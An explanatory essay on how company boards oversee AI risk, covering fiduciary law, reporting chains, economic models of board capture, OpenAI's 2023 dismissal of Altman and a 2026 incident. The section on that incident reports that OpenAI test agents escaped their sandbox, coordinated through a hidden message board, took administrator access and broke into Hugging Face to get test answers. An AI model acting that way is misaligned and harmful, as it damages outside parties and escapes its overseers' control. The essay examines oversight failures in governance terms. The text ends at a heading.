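# How company boards oversee AI risk: executive influence, distance from the work, and differences between legal systems

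## What a board of directors does, and why AI risk strains it

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for directing a company and supervising its executives. At companies that build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, the board also supervises decisions that could harm people who have never dealt with the company. A company's welfare risk is the risk that it harms people, or other beings with interests, outside the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, gives the example of a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm mistakenly flagged. People like this are harmed by AI, mostly without having agreed to it or gained anything in return.

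Two leading AI companies have each added a body to the usual board structure. The board of the charity that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can delay or halt the release of a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint a majority of its directors.

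### Owners, directors and managers

Shareholders own a company, directors direct it and executives manage it. Shareholders have no right to run day-to-day operations and only weak rights to oversee them, as a teaching text on Open Casebook explains. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and every other US state has an equivalent rule. Most directors work part-time and have other jobs, so in practice they appoint a chief executive and let that person and the other officers run the company.

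The board keeps only a few large decisions. They include long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official guide to the state's company law. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes principles of corporate governance, adds executives' pay, the integrity of the accounts and how much risk the company will accept. Some major transactions also need a shareholder vote. But section 141 doesn't require directors to vote on a product launch, however dangerous the product, so their part in releasing a new AI model depends largely on the company's own rules.

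In all of these decisions, directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains that this duty exists because stockholders entrust their capital to other people. Care means making informed decisions. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and it also forbids directors from making the company break the law for profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

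Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The usual test for a lapse of care is gross negligence. Even then, a company's charter (its founding document) may exempt directors from paying damages personally, though it cannot exempt them for disloyalty. The State of Delaware defends this leniency by arguing that sensible stockholders want directors to take good-faith risks. That argument is strongest when those stockholders are the ones who stand to lose. If an AI model injures strangers, a director who approved it after a proper briefing probably faces little risk of liability under the duty of care.

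Boards do much of their detailed work through committees. Under the Delaware Code, a board can give a committee of one or more directors nearly all its powers, but not the power to change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. Unless the company sets a different quorum, a committee of five can meet with three members present, and two of those three can carry the vote. The choice of committee members therefore matters a great deal, even though the full board normally stays responsible for the result, as the OECD stresses.

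### Who the directors are

An inside director is also an executive of the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on its board, and Anthropic's board includes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs it. Inside directors know the business better than the other directors do, but they are judging their own work when the board reviews management.

Independent directors have no job at the company and no close financial or family ties to its management. Many countries also limit how many years someone can serve and still count as independent. These tests screen out obvious conflicts of interest, but they do not show that a director understands machine learning or would be willing to tell a successful founder to stop.

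Other directors owe their seats to a controlling shareholder, who is not always the largest shareholder. The Delaware Code applies the term to anyone with a majority of the votes, anyone entitled to choose a majority of the board, and some holders of a third of the votes who also have managerial power. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity behind OpenAI, held 26% of the company's equity after the restructuring of October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. Yet the Foundation alone appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. These directors still owe their duty to the company and all its shareholders, but they may be quite independent of the executives and much less independent of the shareholder who picked them.

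At Anthropic, the executives and the controlling voters overlap. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, provides for a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. A company owned by the seven co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, will hold that share.

Arrangements like these are possible because much of Delaware company law is a default that a company's charter can replace. A charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, or give some directors more votes than others. A company's governance autonomy is the extent to which it can choose its own rules of control and supervision. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company used this freedom to create a class of stock that only the trust holds. The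 stock earns no money and exists to elect and remove directors. Other legal systems prescribe more of the structure. Some require a supervisory board with no executives, often with seats for employees.

None of these categories rules out board capture, in which directors defer to the executives they are meant to supervise. When OpenAI's board formed its first safety committee in May 2024, the four members included Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company's projects. That does not prove that the other three deferred to him, but such an arrangement makes deference easy. OpenAI later rebuilt the committee without him, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

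### From the public to the safety team

The board is one link in a chain of delegation. The public relies on lawmakers, who leave much of company governance to shareholders or, in OpenAI's case, to a founding charity. The owners choose a board, which appoints a chief executive, who employs the safety staff. Information has to travel back up the same chain.

A decision about how much danger is acceptable is the thing most easily lost between the public and lawmakers. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that regulators should set that level through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, where the US authority allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a limit, even for itself. Each company's safeguards in effect set its tolerance for risk, and outsiders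 could not tell what that tolerance was.

Lawmakers give the power to choose directors mainly to a company's founders and investors. People with neither shares nor a board seat are left out unless another law protects them. Shareholders' power is also limited, because electing and removing directors takes time. A shareholder who objects to an AI model's release cannot overrule it, and the model may have been on the market for months by the time new directors take office.

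Boards pass most decisions on to the chief executive, and few AI companies have written down how directors would check those decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies. On board-level oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each received 90% and Anthropic 25%. The other nine received 10% or less, and chief executives generally kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead. A board that asks hard questions without a written requirement would score poorly because the scores measure written commitments, but it could easily abandon that practice under pressure.

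Safety staff, who are closest to the evidence, are furthest from the board. Campos and colleagues point out that managers at every level have reasons to report good news, and the leadership may end up with a small fraction of the information it needs to judge a risk. Staff may also be too afraid to report a risk at all. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that people in their line of work see risks before anyone else, and that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Theirs is one side of a dispute, but they do identify a weakness that no committee can fix from above, because directors cannot ask about a danger that nobody has mentioned.

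Directors therefore do distant monitoring, meaning that they are not present where the work is done and depend on reports from the people they supervise. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) recounts an extreme example from 2022, when OpenAI's board apparently learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT.

The chain leaves out some sources of pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes frontier AI as having no single centre of control, and also considers the influence of large investors and businesses that use the models. Those groups can put pressure on a company from outside, but they do not appoint or dismiss its chief executive.

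### Where AI strains the model

Distance and delegation are ordinary problems, and boards of banks and drug companies live with them. AI makes them harder in three ways.

Much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company. About 30% of the roughly 240,000 words in Anthropic's filing concern risks, and Chakravorti observes that even catastrophe and job losses appear there as possible costs to Anthropic. This is to be expected in a prospectus, which exists to inform investors. But an ordinary board sees harm in much the same way, counting an injury to an outsider once it threatens the company with a lawsuit, a new regulation or a loss of customers. Directors may never count harm as a cost if it is spread thinly across many people or is hard to trace to one company's model.

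The law expects boards to monitor the dangers most central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose board had no committee and no regular process for monitoring food safety. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that directors could be in a similar position if their company depends on AI agents and has no system for reporting the agents' risks to the board. The case is an example of ex-post review, a check made after the event, such as a lawsuit, an investigation or a penalty. The protection it offers customers is indirect, because the claim concerned the directors' duty to the company, and people who ate the ice cream would have had to sue separately.

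AI capabilities also change between board meetings. Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. On that timeline, a board that meets quarterly would have six meetings to prepare. Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the SSC in September 2026, gives a much wider range, from several months to several years.

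Speed makes ex-ante review, a check made before a company trains, uses or releases a model, more important. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes one example, the SSC's briefing on safety evaluations before a major release. An aircraft becomes dangerous mainly once it flies, but Campos and colleagues warn that an AI system could escape its developers' control during training. They want developers to repeat their tests throughout training and after release. A board that reviews a model only just before release therefore misses part of the period when the model could be dangerous.

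Finally, executives know far more than non-executive directors, who rarely have the same access to information. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) concludes that a board needs an independent ally inside the company, because it otherwise depends heavily on the executives it is supposed to oversee. Delaware law to some extent rewards that dependence, because it fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. The State of Delaware adds that directors should read such reports critically. That is hard to do with a safety evaluation, because a director would need to know which dangerous abilities the testers looked for, how hard they tried to bring them out, and whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

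### The comparison with financial reporting

Boards supervise financial reporting reasonably well, even though few directors could audit a large company's accounts themselves, because they can rely on standards and checks that other people have built. Accounting standards come from outside the company. Listed companies in the United States must have an audit committee and hire an external auditor. Many also have internal auditors who report to that committee, so they do not depend on the managers whose work they examine. When the accounts turn out to be wrong, the company can restate them by a definite amount and, in some cases, recover executives' bonuses. Even a director with no accounting training can learn something by asking whether the auditor signed the accounts.

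A director who asks whether a new model is safe enough gets a less useful answer. AI companies hire outside specialists to test their models, but those specialists have no settled standards like those in accounting, and the company usually chooses the passing thresholds. The measurements are also weaker. A test can show how many hacking tasks a model completes, but converting that score into a yearly probability of serious damage remains difficult, as Campos and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. Regular internal audits would help directors keep up with changing systems, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), though frequent audits also slow the work down.

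Financial reporting developed slowly, and it still fails. In 2002, Congress required listed companies to have audit committees, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom that their auditors had not stopped. Investigators could compare those companies' books with the money that had changed hands, but directors have no such record for checking executives' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.

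## How news of AI risk reaches the directors

At OpenAI, a warning from a model's test results is supposed to go to the safety staff, then to an internal advisory group, the chief executive and finally the Safety and Security Committee. People at each stage can stop it, often without meaning to.

### The route at OpenAI

News of AI risk starts with the staff who test a model before its release. At OpenAI, they measure what the model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit security flaws. They have to decide whether a strange result is a bug, the model taking a shortcut or a sign of real danger. If they choose an innocent explanation, a warning may go no further. Warning signs can also go unnoticed when a test isn't monitored. OpenAI has software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road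 ahead* (2026), it was not running on the tests that went badly wrong in July 2026.

Safety staff then judge how serious the result is and whether to report it to more senior people. An employee may not report it because they are busy or because they are afraid of losing their job. The complaint from the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October is relevant to the second reason.

If the staff do raise it, the warning goes to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes its members as safety leaders from across the company who assess models and their safeguards and advise OpenAI's leadership. The group can decide that a warning needs no further action if it concludes that the model has not crossed one of OpenAI's danger thresholds, or that the existing safeguards are good enough. Its members understand the evidence better than most directors would,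 but they work for the leadership they advise.

The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Withholding information from the board is probably easiest to justify at this stage, because an executive who has listened to the advice and made a decision may consider the question settled and report the decision without the earlier doubts.

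The Safety and Security Committee is the last step before the full board, and its members choose what to pass on. The committee can demand reports from executives and overrule their decisions, but its members are part-time directors who can't request a report on a problem they don't know about.

Much of this route depends on a voluntary policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that follow OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the company published a second, narrower policy in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the new policy, but that policy leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. As of September, OpenAI had not updated the older framework for 17 months, so it did not reflect the committee's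 move to the charity's board.

How news of AI risk reaches Anthropic's board is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that the company defer to its board over the release of a dangerous model.

### How much gets lost

Each extra hand-off can reduce the number of warnings that reach the directors, as an invented example shows. Suppose a warning passes from a test to the staff running it, then to the safety staff, the advisory group, the chief executive and the committee. If 80% of warnings get through each of these five hand-offs, 80 of every 100 remain after the first, 64 after the second and about 33 after the fifth. If the safety staff saw each test result themselves and reported directly to the committee, there would be only two hand-offs and 64 warnings would arrive.

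Small improvements at one step don't help much. To get 90 of 100 warnings through five hand-offs, people at every step would have to pass on about 98% of what they receive.

Nobody publishes the real rates at which warnings are passed on. A committee should not want every warning, because most odd test results are harmless and directors who received all of them would soon stop reading. The example treats every warning as equally likely to get through, whereas sensible staff would drop the trivial ones and pass on the serious ones. There is reason to doubt that this happens reliably, because the seriousness of a result often lies in technical detail, and each summary on the way up tends to remove some of it. The losses may also have a common cause. If everyone believes that the company must avoid a delay, people at all five hand-offs will tend to play down warnings.

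### How many boards have a route at all

Most AI companies have not written down how news of AI risk should reach the board, as their low scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* showed. In December 2025, six researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each mark with a quotation and a reason. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

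OpenAI and Naver were the only companies to score above 25% for board oversight because their policies gave a board committee a role in AI risk. OpenAI's policy names the Safety and Security Committee. Under Naver's policy, a working group picks the issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Anthropic's policy at the time left the decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who would inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This gave directors some information but assigned no particular group of them to examine it.

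In the same study, Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and it scored 75% for this. Three others, including Microsoft, mentioned something similar, and the median score was zero. Taken with the board scores, this means that OpenAI and Naver had a committee to receive warnings but no documented officer whose job was to bring them. Anthropic had no such committee. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might have given warnings another route to the board.

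The researchers checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a committee that meets twice a year and hears only from the chief executive.

Large companies in general, most of which use AI rather than build it, are not far ahead. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* collects several surveys. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found that 39% of Fortune 100 boards had some form of AI oversight, which could be a committee, an ethics board or just one director with relevant expertise. In McKinsey's survey of directors, 66% said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, and nearly one in three said it was not on their agendas. The National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, found that 6% of boards had a committee dedicated to AI and 17% had a plan to educate directors about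 it.

The 39% and 6% figures differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because they cover different companies, so averaging them would be a mistake. A low figure is also less worrying for supermarket chains, whose audit committees can probably handle AI along with other software, than for companies training frontier models. The figures still matter to AI developers because boards recruit from other boards, and few experienced directors will have learned elsewhere what a good briefing on AI risk looks like.

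### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, presents a mathematical model of what a chief executive chooses to tell directors. It gives a reason to doubt that a stricter board would solve the problem of missing information.

In the model, the board advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive knows things about the business that the directors do not, and would like to make a somewhat different decision from the one that is best for shareholders. The chief executive first decides whether to share the information. The board then decides how closely to monitor, and closer monitoring makes the board more likely to take over the decision. If the board does not take over, it gives advice and the chief executive decides. Good information improves the board's advice, but it also makes the board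 better at intervening.

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Say that good advice is worth 10 points to a chief executive who keeps control of the decision, and that losing control costs 40. A board that hears nothing gives no useful advice and never intervenes, so silence is worth zero. If an informed board would step in with probability *p*, then speaking up is worth:

10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p*

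With a friendly board that steps in 10% of the time, candour is worth 9 − 4 = 5 points to the chief executive, so the chief executive talks. The value falls to 5 − 20 = −15 points with a strict board that steps in half the time, and the chief executive says nothing. Candour stops being worthwhile once the board steps in more than 20% of the time. The strict board therefore knows less than the friendly one and supervises less well.

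Adams and Ferreira concluded that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management. Their argument applies mainly to a single board that both advises and monitors management, as American boards do. It is much weaker where separate bodies do these jobs, because a chief executive can then seek advice without briefing the people most likely to intervene.

The model relies on the chief executive wanting the board's advice, but the head of an AI company who employs hundreds of leading researchers may not think that part-time directors can add much about an AI model's safety. If advice is worth 2 points instead of 10, the tipping point falls from 20% to about 5%, and the executive tells even a fairly relaxed board nothing. Expert directors could therefore help in ways other than catching mistakes, because an executive who values the opinion of Zico Kolter or Paul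 Christiano has a reason to tell them more.

The model is a poor guide in other respects. It measures success by shareholder value, so a friendly board that is "optimal" in the model could still leave the public exposed to serious harm. It also assumes that the chief executive alone controls what the board learns. In practice, staff, auditors and regulators can tell directors things the chief executive would rather keep private, and rules can require that certain facts go to the board. The argument against strict boards therefore applies only to those that rely on the chief executive for all their information.

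### Directors who live far away

Economists have also studied physical distance. In *Does the Location of Directors Matter?*, Alam, Chen, Ciccotello and Ryan (2014) used more than 4,000 home addresses to measure how far directors of American companies lived from headquarters, concentrating on directors with no other ties to the company. Companies whose business was harder to understand from outside tended to have more of these directors living nearby, which suggests that being close helps them gather information.

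When boards had fewer local directors, their decisions to dismiss a chief executive followed the share price more closely, and they paid chief executives more in shares and options. One plausible explanation is that directors who cannot easily pick up news in person rely on the share price because anyone can see it. This may not be a sign of laziness or weakness, since they were quicker than nearby directors to punish a falling share price.

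In *Globalizing the Boardroom*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2012) studied independent directors who lived abroad and sat on the boards of large American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1998 to 2006. These directors missed more meetings. Companies that had them were more likely to misreport their accounts intentionally, paid their chief executives more and were less likely to dismiss them for poor results. These companies also performed worse overall, particularly when they did little business in the director's home region. The one clear benefit was that they made better acquisitions in the regions their foreign directors came from.

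In decisions about dismissals, poor performance mattered more to boards with distant directors in one study and less to boards with foreign directors in the other. These results may not conflict, because directors who live abroad also face time zone differences, unfamiliar law and fewer local contacts. Neither study proves that distance caused the differences, because companies choose their directors, and a chief executive who dislikes supervision might prefer directors who live far away.

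Their numbers should not be applied to AI companies. Alam and co-authors measured distance in miles, but at an AI company directors' access to the people running the tests matters more. A director could live near OpenAI's offices and still never see a raw test result. Both studies also measured things like pay, dismissals, accounts and profits, which don't show whether outsiders were harmed.

The finding about share prices suggests that distant directors rely on public numbers, and AI safety has no public number comparable to a share price. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, but their price reflects expected profit and could rise when the company releases a dangerous model. Directors who want a simple measure of safety will mostly have to use test scores that the company produces. The foreign directors' success with acquisitions is more encouraging, because it suggests that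 outsiders can make up for distance with knowledge the executives lack.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's reporting route failed in the summer of 2026. AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own, escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its accompanying statement.

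| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left the first message for other agents on an improvised message board. | OpenAI has not identified anyone who noticed that day. |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet when they were not supposed to. | An internal team saw this and some of the message board activity. |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and the message board. They advised that stopping the test "was not required". |
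| July 5 | After the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, staff opened a security incident. | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests. | OpenAI has not named the people who approved this. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not notice. |
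| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. | The public knew of the attack but not of OpenAI's part in it. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack. | OpenAI's security staff knew, and then its executives and Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement. | The public knew. |

In late May, one group of employees saw the agents communicating, and on June 27 the on-call staff linked the message board to the hacking test. Yet the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not have all of this information, and the tests restarted two days later. Even if no one hid anything, the information did not reach the people deciding what to do, who were still several steps below the board.

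OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted. In its statement of the same day, the company used the stronger "should" instead of "could". OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company tuned the software knowing what the agents had done.

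*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* investigation into emails in which two employees told top executives they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, so there is good evidence for the exchange. The two employees, who are unnamed, are the only source for the claim that no extra security measures followed.

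The *Financial Times* had reported something similar in July. According to OODA Loop's summary, some interviewees said OpenAI had heard warnings that its training methods could lead to a runaway hacking incident, after earlier tests in which models could escape and attempt real damage. These sources were also anonymous, and people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. But if both accounts are right, better communication among junior staff would not have been enough, because the general warning had reached the executives and they prioritized the schedule.

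OpenAI has not said publicly when the Safety and Security Committee first heard about these events. In its July 21 disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new controls, so the committee must have known by about then. The company has not said whether the committee saw the employees' emails or heard about the late May observations, the June 27 alert, the administrator access that responders found on July 5, or the decision to resume testing. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to explain how it had kept the committee informed.

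The date the committee first heard about the July 5 compromise would show what kind of failure this was. If its members knew and let the tests restart, they misjudged the danger. If they first heard on July 20, they had no chance to judge it, and the fault lies in how news reached them. They may also have received a reassuring summary in early July that left out the alarming parts, which would be the hardest case to detect afterwards.

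The outside investigation could not settle this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period begins with the restart and leaves out the weeks in which staff had seen warning signs. The investigators were also studying the agents' behaviour, not the company's management. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response to the warning signs.

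The silence is more puzzling because OpenAI has told its directors about a security problem it recognised before. Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that when a hacker stole information from the company's internal messaging system, OpenAI told its staff and its board but not the public. Agents leaving each other notes during a test are a less familiar problem than a human intruder, and no team is responsible for them in the same way. OpenAI admits that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

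The incident also fell outside the board committee's normal review, which takes place when a model is released. The agents mainly responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A commentary in Fortune (2026), published a week after OpenAI's disclosure, argued that focusing on release dates ignores how heavily AI companies use their most advanced models internally, where they can already endanger outsiders. That criticism is hard to rebut after an unreleased model attacked another company. It also applies to Anthropic and Meta, which have both said that their models broke into real systems during testing.

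OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, a rule that would probably have changed the outcome on June 27. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. In September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). California sued over the hack in November, and OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem every major AI lab faces (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

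Most of these changes concern the early stages of reporting, before news reaches the directors. The new response plan in OpenAI's technical report covers when staff should escalate a model's misbehaviour, which teams must respond and who has the authority to decide. It does not set a severity threshold at which someone must tell the Safety and Security Committee.

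## How executives gain the upper hand over a board

A board that learns of a danger in time may still be unable to act on it. A chief executive can capture a board by helping to choose its directors, holding enough votes to replace them, or being able to take most of the staff along after a dismissal. OpenAI's board faced more than one of these problems in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days.

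### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a business. Its directors owed their duty to the charity's mission and had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified that a charity's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Schizer was a paid witness for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who took the company to trial in 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The trouble that followed the dismissal had little to do with whether the directors had the legal power to act.

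Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, the four told Altman he was fired. The only reason they gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company hours later.

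OpenAI's board had prepared very little for the reaction to its firing of Sam Altman. GeekWire, a technology news site that reconstructed the weekend from court records, found that the board told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, only the night before that she would become interim chief executive. Murati told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, about the firing 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. By the night of the firing, the head of research had resigned, and many other employees were telling Altman and Brockman that they would leave too.

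OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft, whose lawyers prepared a new subsidiary over the weekend. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match the pay and shares that staff stood to lose. On Sunday, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that his company was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

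More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, according to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which cites a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat (Fortune, 2023). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman returned as chief executive at once but did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

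Stokel-Walker reports that a later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about AI safety. Under the plan Altman discussed with Microsoft's executives on November 21, Taylor would handle that review. Trust and safety are harder to separate than the review's conclusion implies, because directors who doubt what their chief executive tells them must also doubt what he tells them about safety tests.

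### Rival accounts of the dismissal

Most of the detail about the directors' reasons came out at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in spring 2026. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). He had spent about a year gathering evidence (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. Murati complained that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*,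 2026).

Altman disputed this in court, saying he had not tried to deceive the board and that there had been "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Quartz (2026) reported that he also called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the directors had given him little justification.

Nadella criticized the board's competence. He called its handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Musk's lawyers offered a third theory, that Microsoft had worked its way into OpenAI and used the crisis to take over the board.

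The case against Altman rests on more than the directors' word. Executives who worked closely with him described similar behaviour under oath, and Sutskever wrote his memo before the dismissal. But Altman's critics may be biased, since the directors had a decision to defend and Murati and Musk now run competing AI companies. An advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not decide whether Altman misled his board.

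The staff letter doesn't settle the question either. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and he still stood by his memo's description of Altman. A signature showed what an employee wanted to happen next, but it was weak evidence of whom they believed, particularly as the directors had given employees only one vague sentence to judge by.

The directors may well have been right about Altman and still have handled the dismissal badly.

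### Choosing the directors

Chief executives of American companies generally approve the list of candidates for the board, and shareholders almost always elect the people on it. Candidates who seem likely to challenge the chief executive may never be nominated.

Text messages show that Altman discussed possible OpenAI directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives on November 21, while he was negotiating his return. GeekWire later published the candidates' names from an unredacted court exhibit. The Microsoft side rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that he had objected to their ties to competitors. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

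Altman then proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. When Microsoft's president objected that Summers was too unpredictable, Altman asked, "can you guys live with it?" Altman plainly did not get everything he wanted, but he and the company's biggest investor were helping to choose the board that would investigate his conduct. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was formally free to do so, but by then Microsoft had offered jobs to the staff.

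Economists have a model of why directors give ground like this. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, treat vacant board seats as something that the existing directors and the chief executive bargain over, openly or tacitly. The chief executive's bargaining power comes from seeming more able than any likely successor. Directors cannot observe ability directly, so they estimate it from past results and revise the estimate as new results come in. In a simplified form:

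leverage = *A* − *R*

Here *A* is what the directors expect the company to gain under the current chief executive, and *R* is what they expect it to gain under the best available replacement.

Suppose *A* is $100 million a year and *R* is $90 million. The directors would make concessions worth up to $10 million to keep the chief executive. After an excellent year they raise *A* to $130 million, and the chief executive's leverage grows to $40 million. The chief executive can use some of that leverage to get more pay and some to get friendlier directors, who will supervise less closely. If a bad year then cuts *A* to $85 million, the chief executive loses that leverage, and the board can insist on independent directors or look for a replacement. But friendlier directors may be slower to notice the bad year or to act on it.

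Supervision therefore tends to weaken at successful companies, which makes the effects of weak boards hard to measure. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2001), a survey of earlier research, found no link between a board's composition and the company's performance, although composition was associated with different decisions about replacing chief executives. Weak boards could still be harmful, because if success weakens boards, a company can have a weak board and good results at the same time.

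The chief executive of an AI company can gain leverage over safety decisions by succeeding at something else, such as attracting users. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. That growth must have raised most people's estimate of Altman's ability, but directors could learn almost nothing from it about welfare risk.

Keeping the chief executive out of nominations would block the most direct form of this influence, as would letting an outside body fill some of the seats. An easier measure, also implied by the model, is to raise *R* by always having a credible successor ready, which gives the board less reason to make concessions.

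### How much of OpenAI's board arrived after Altman

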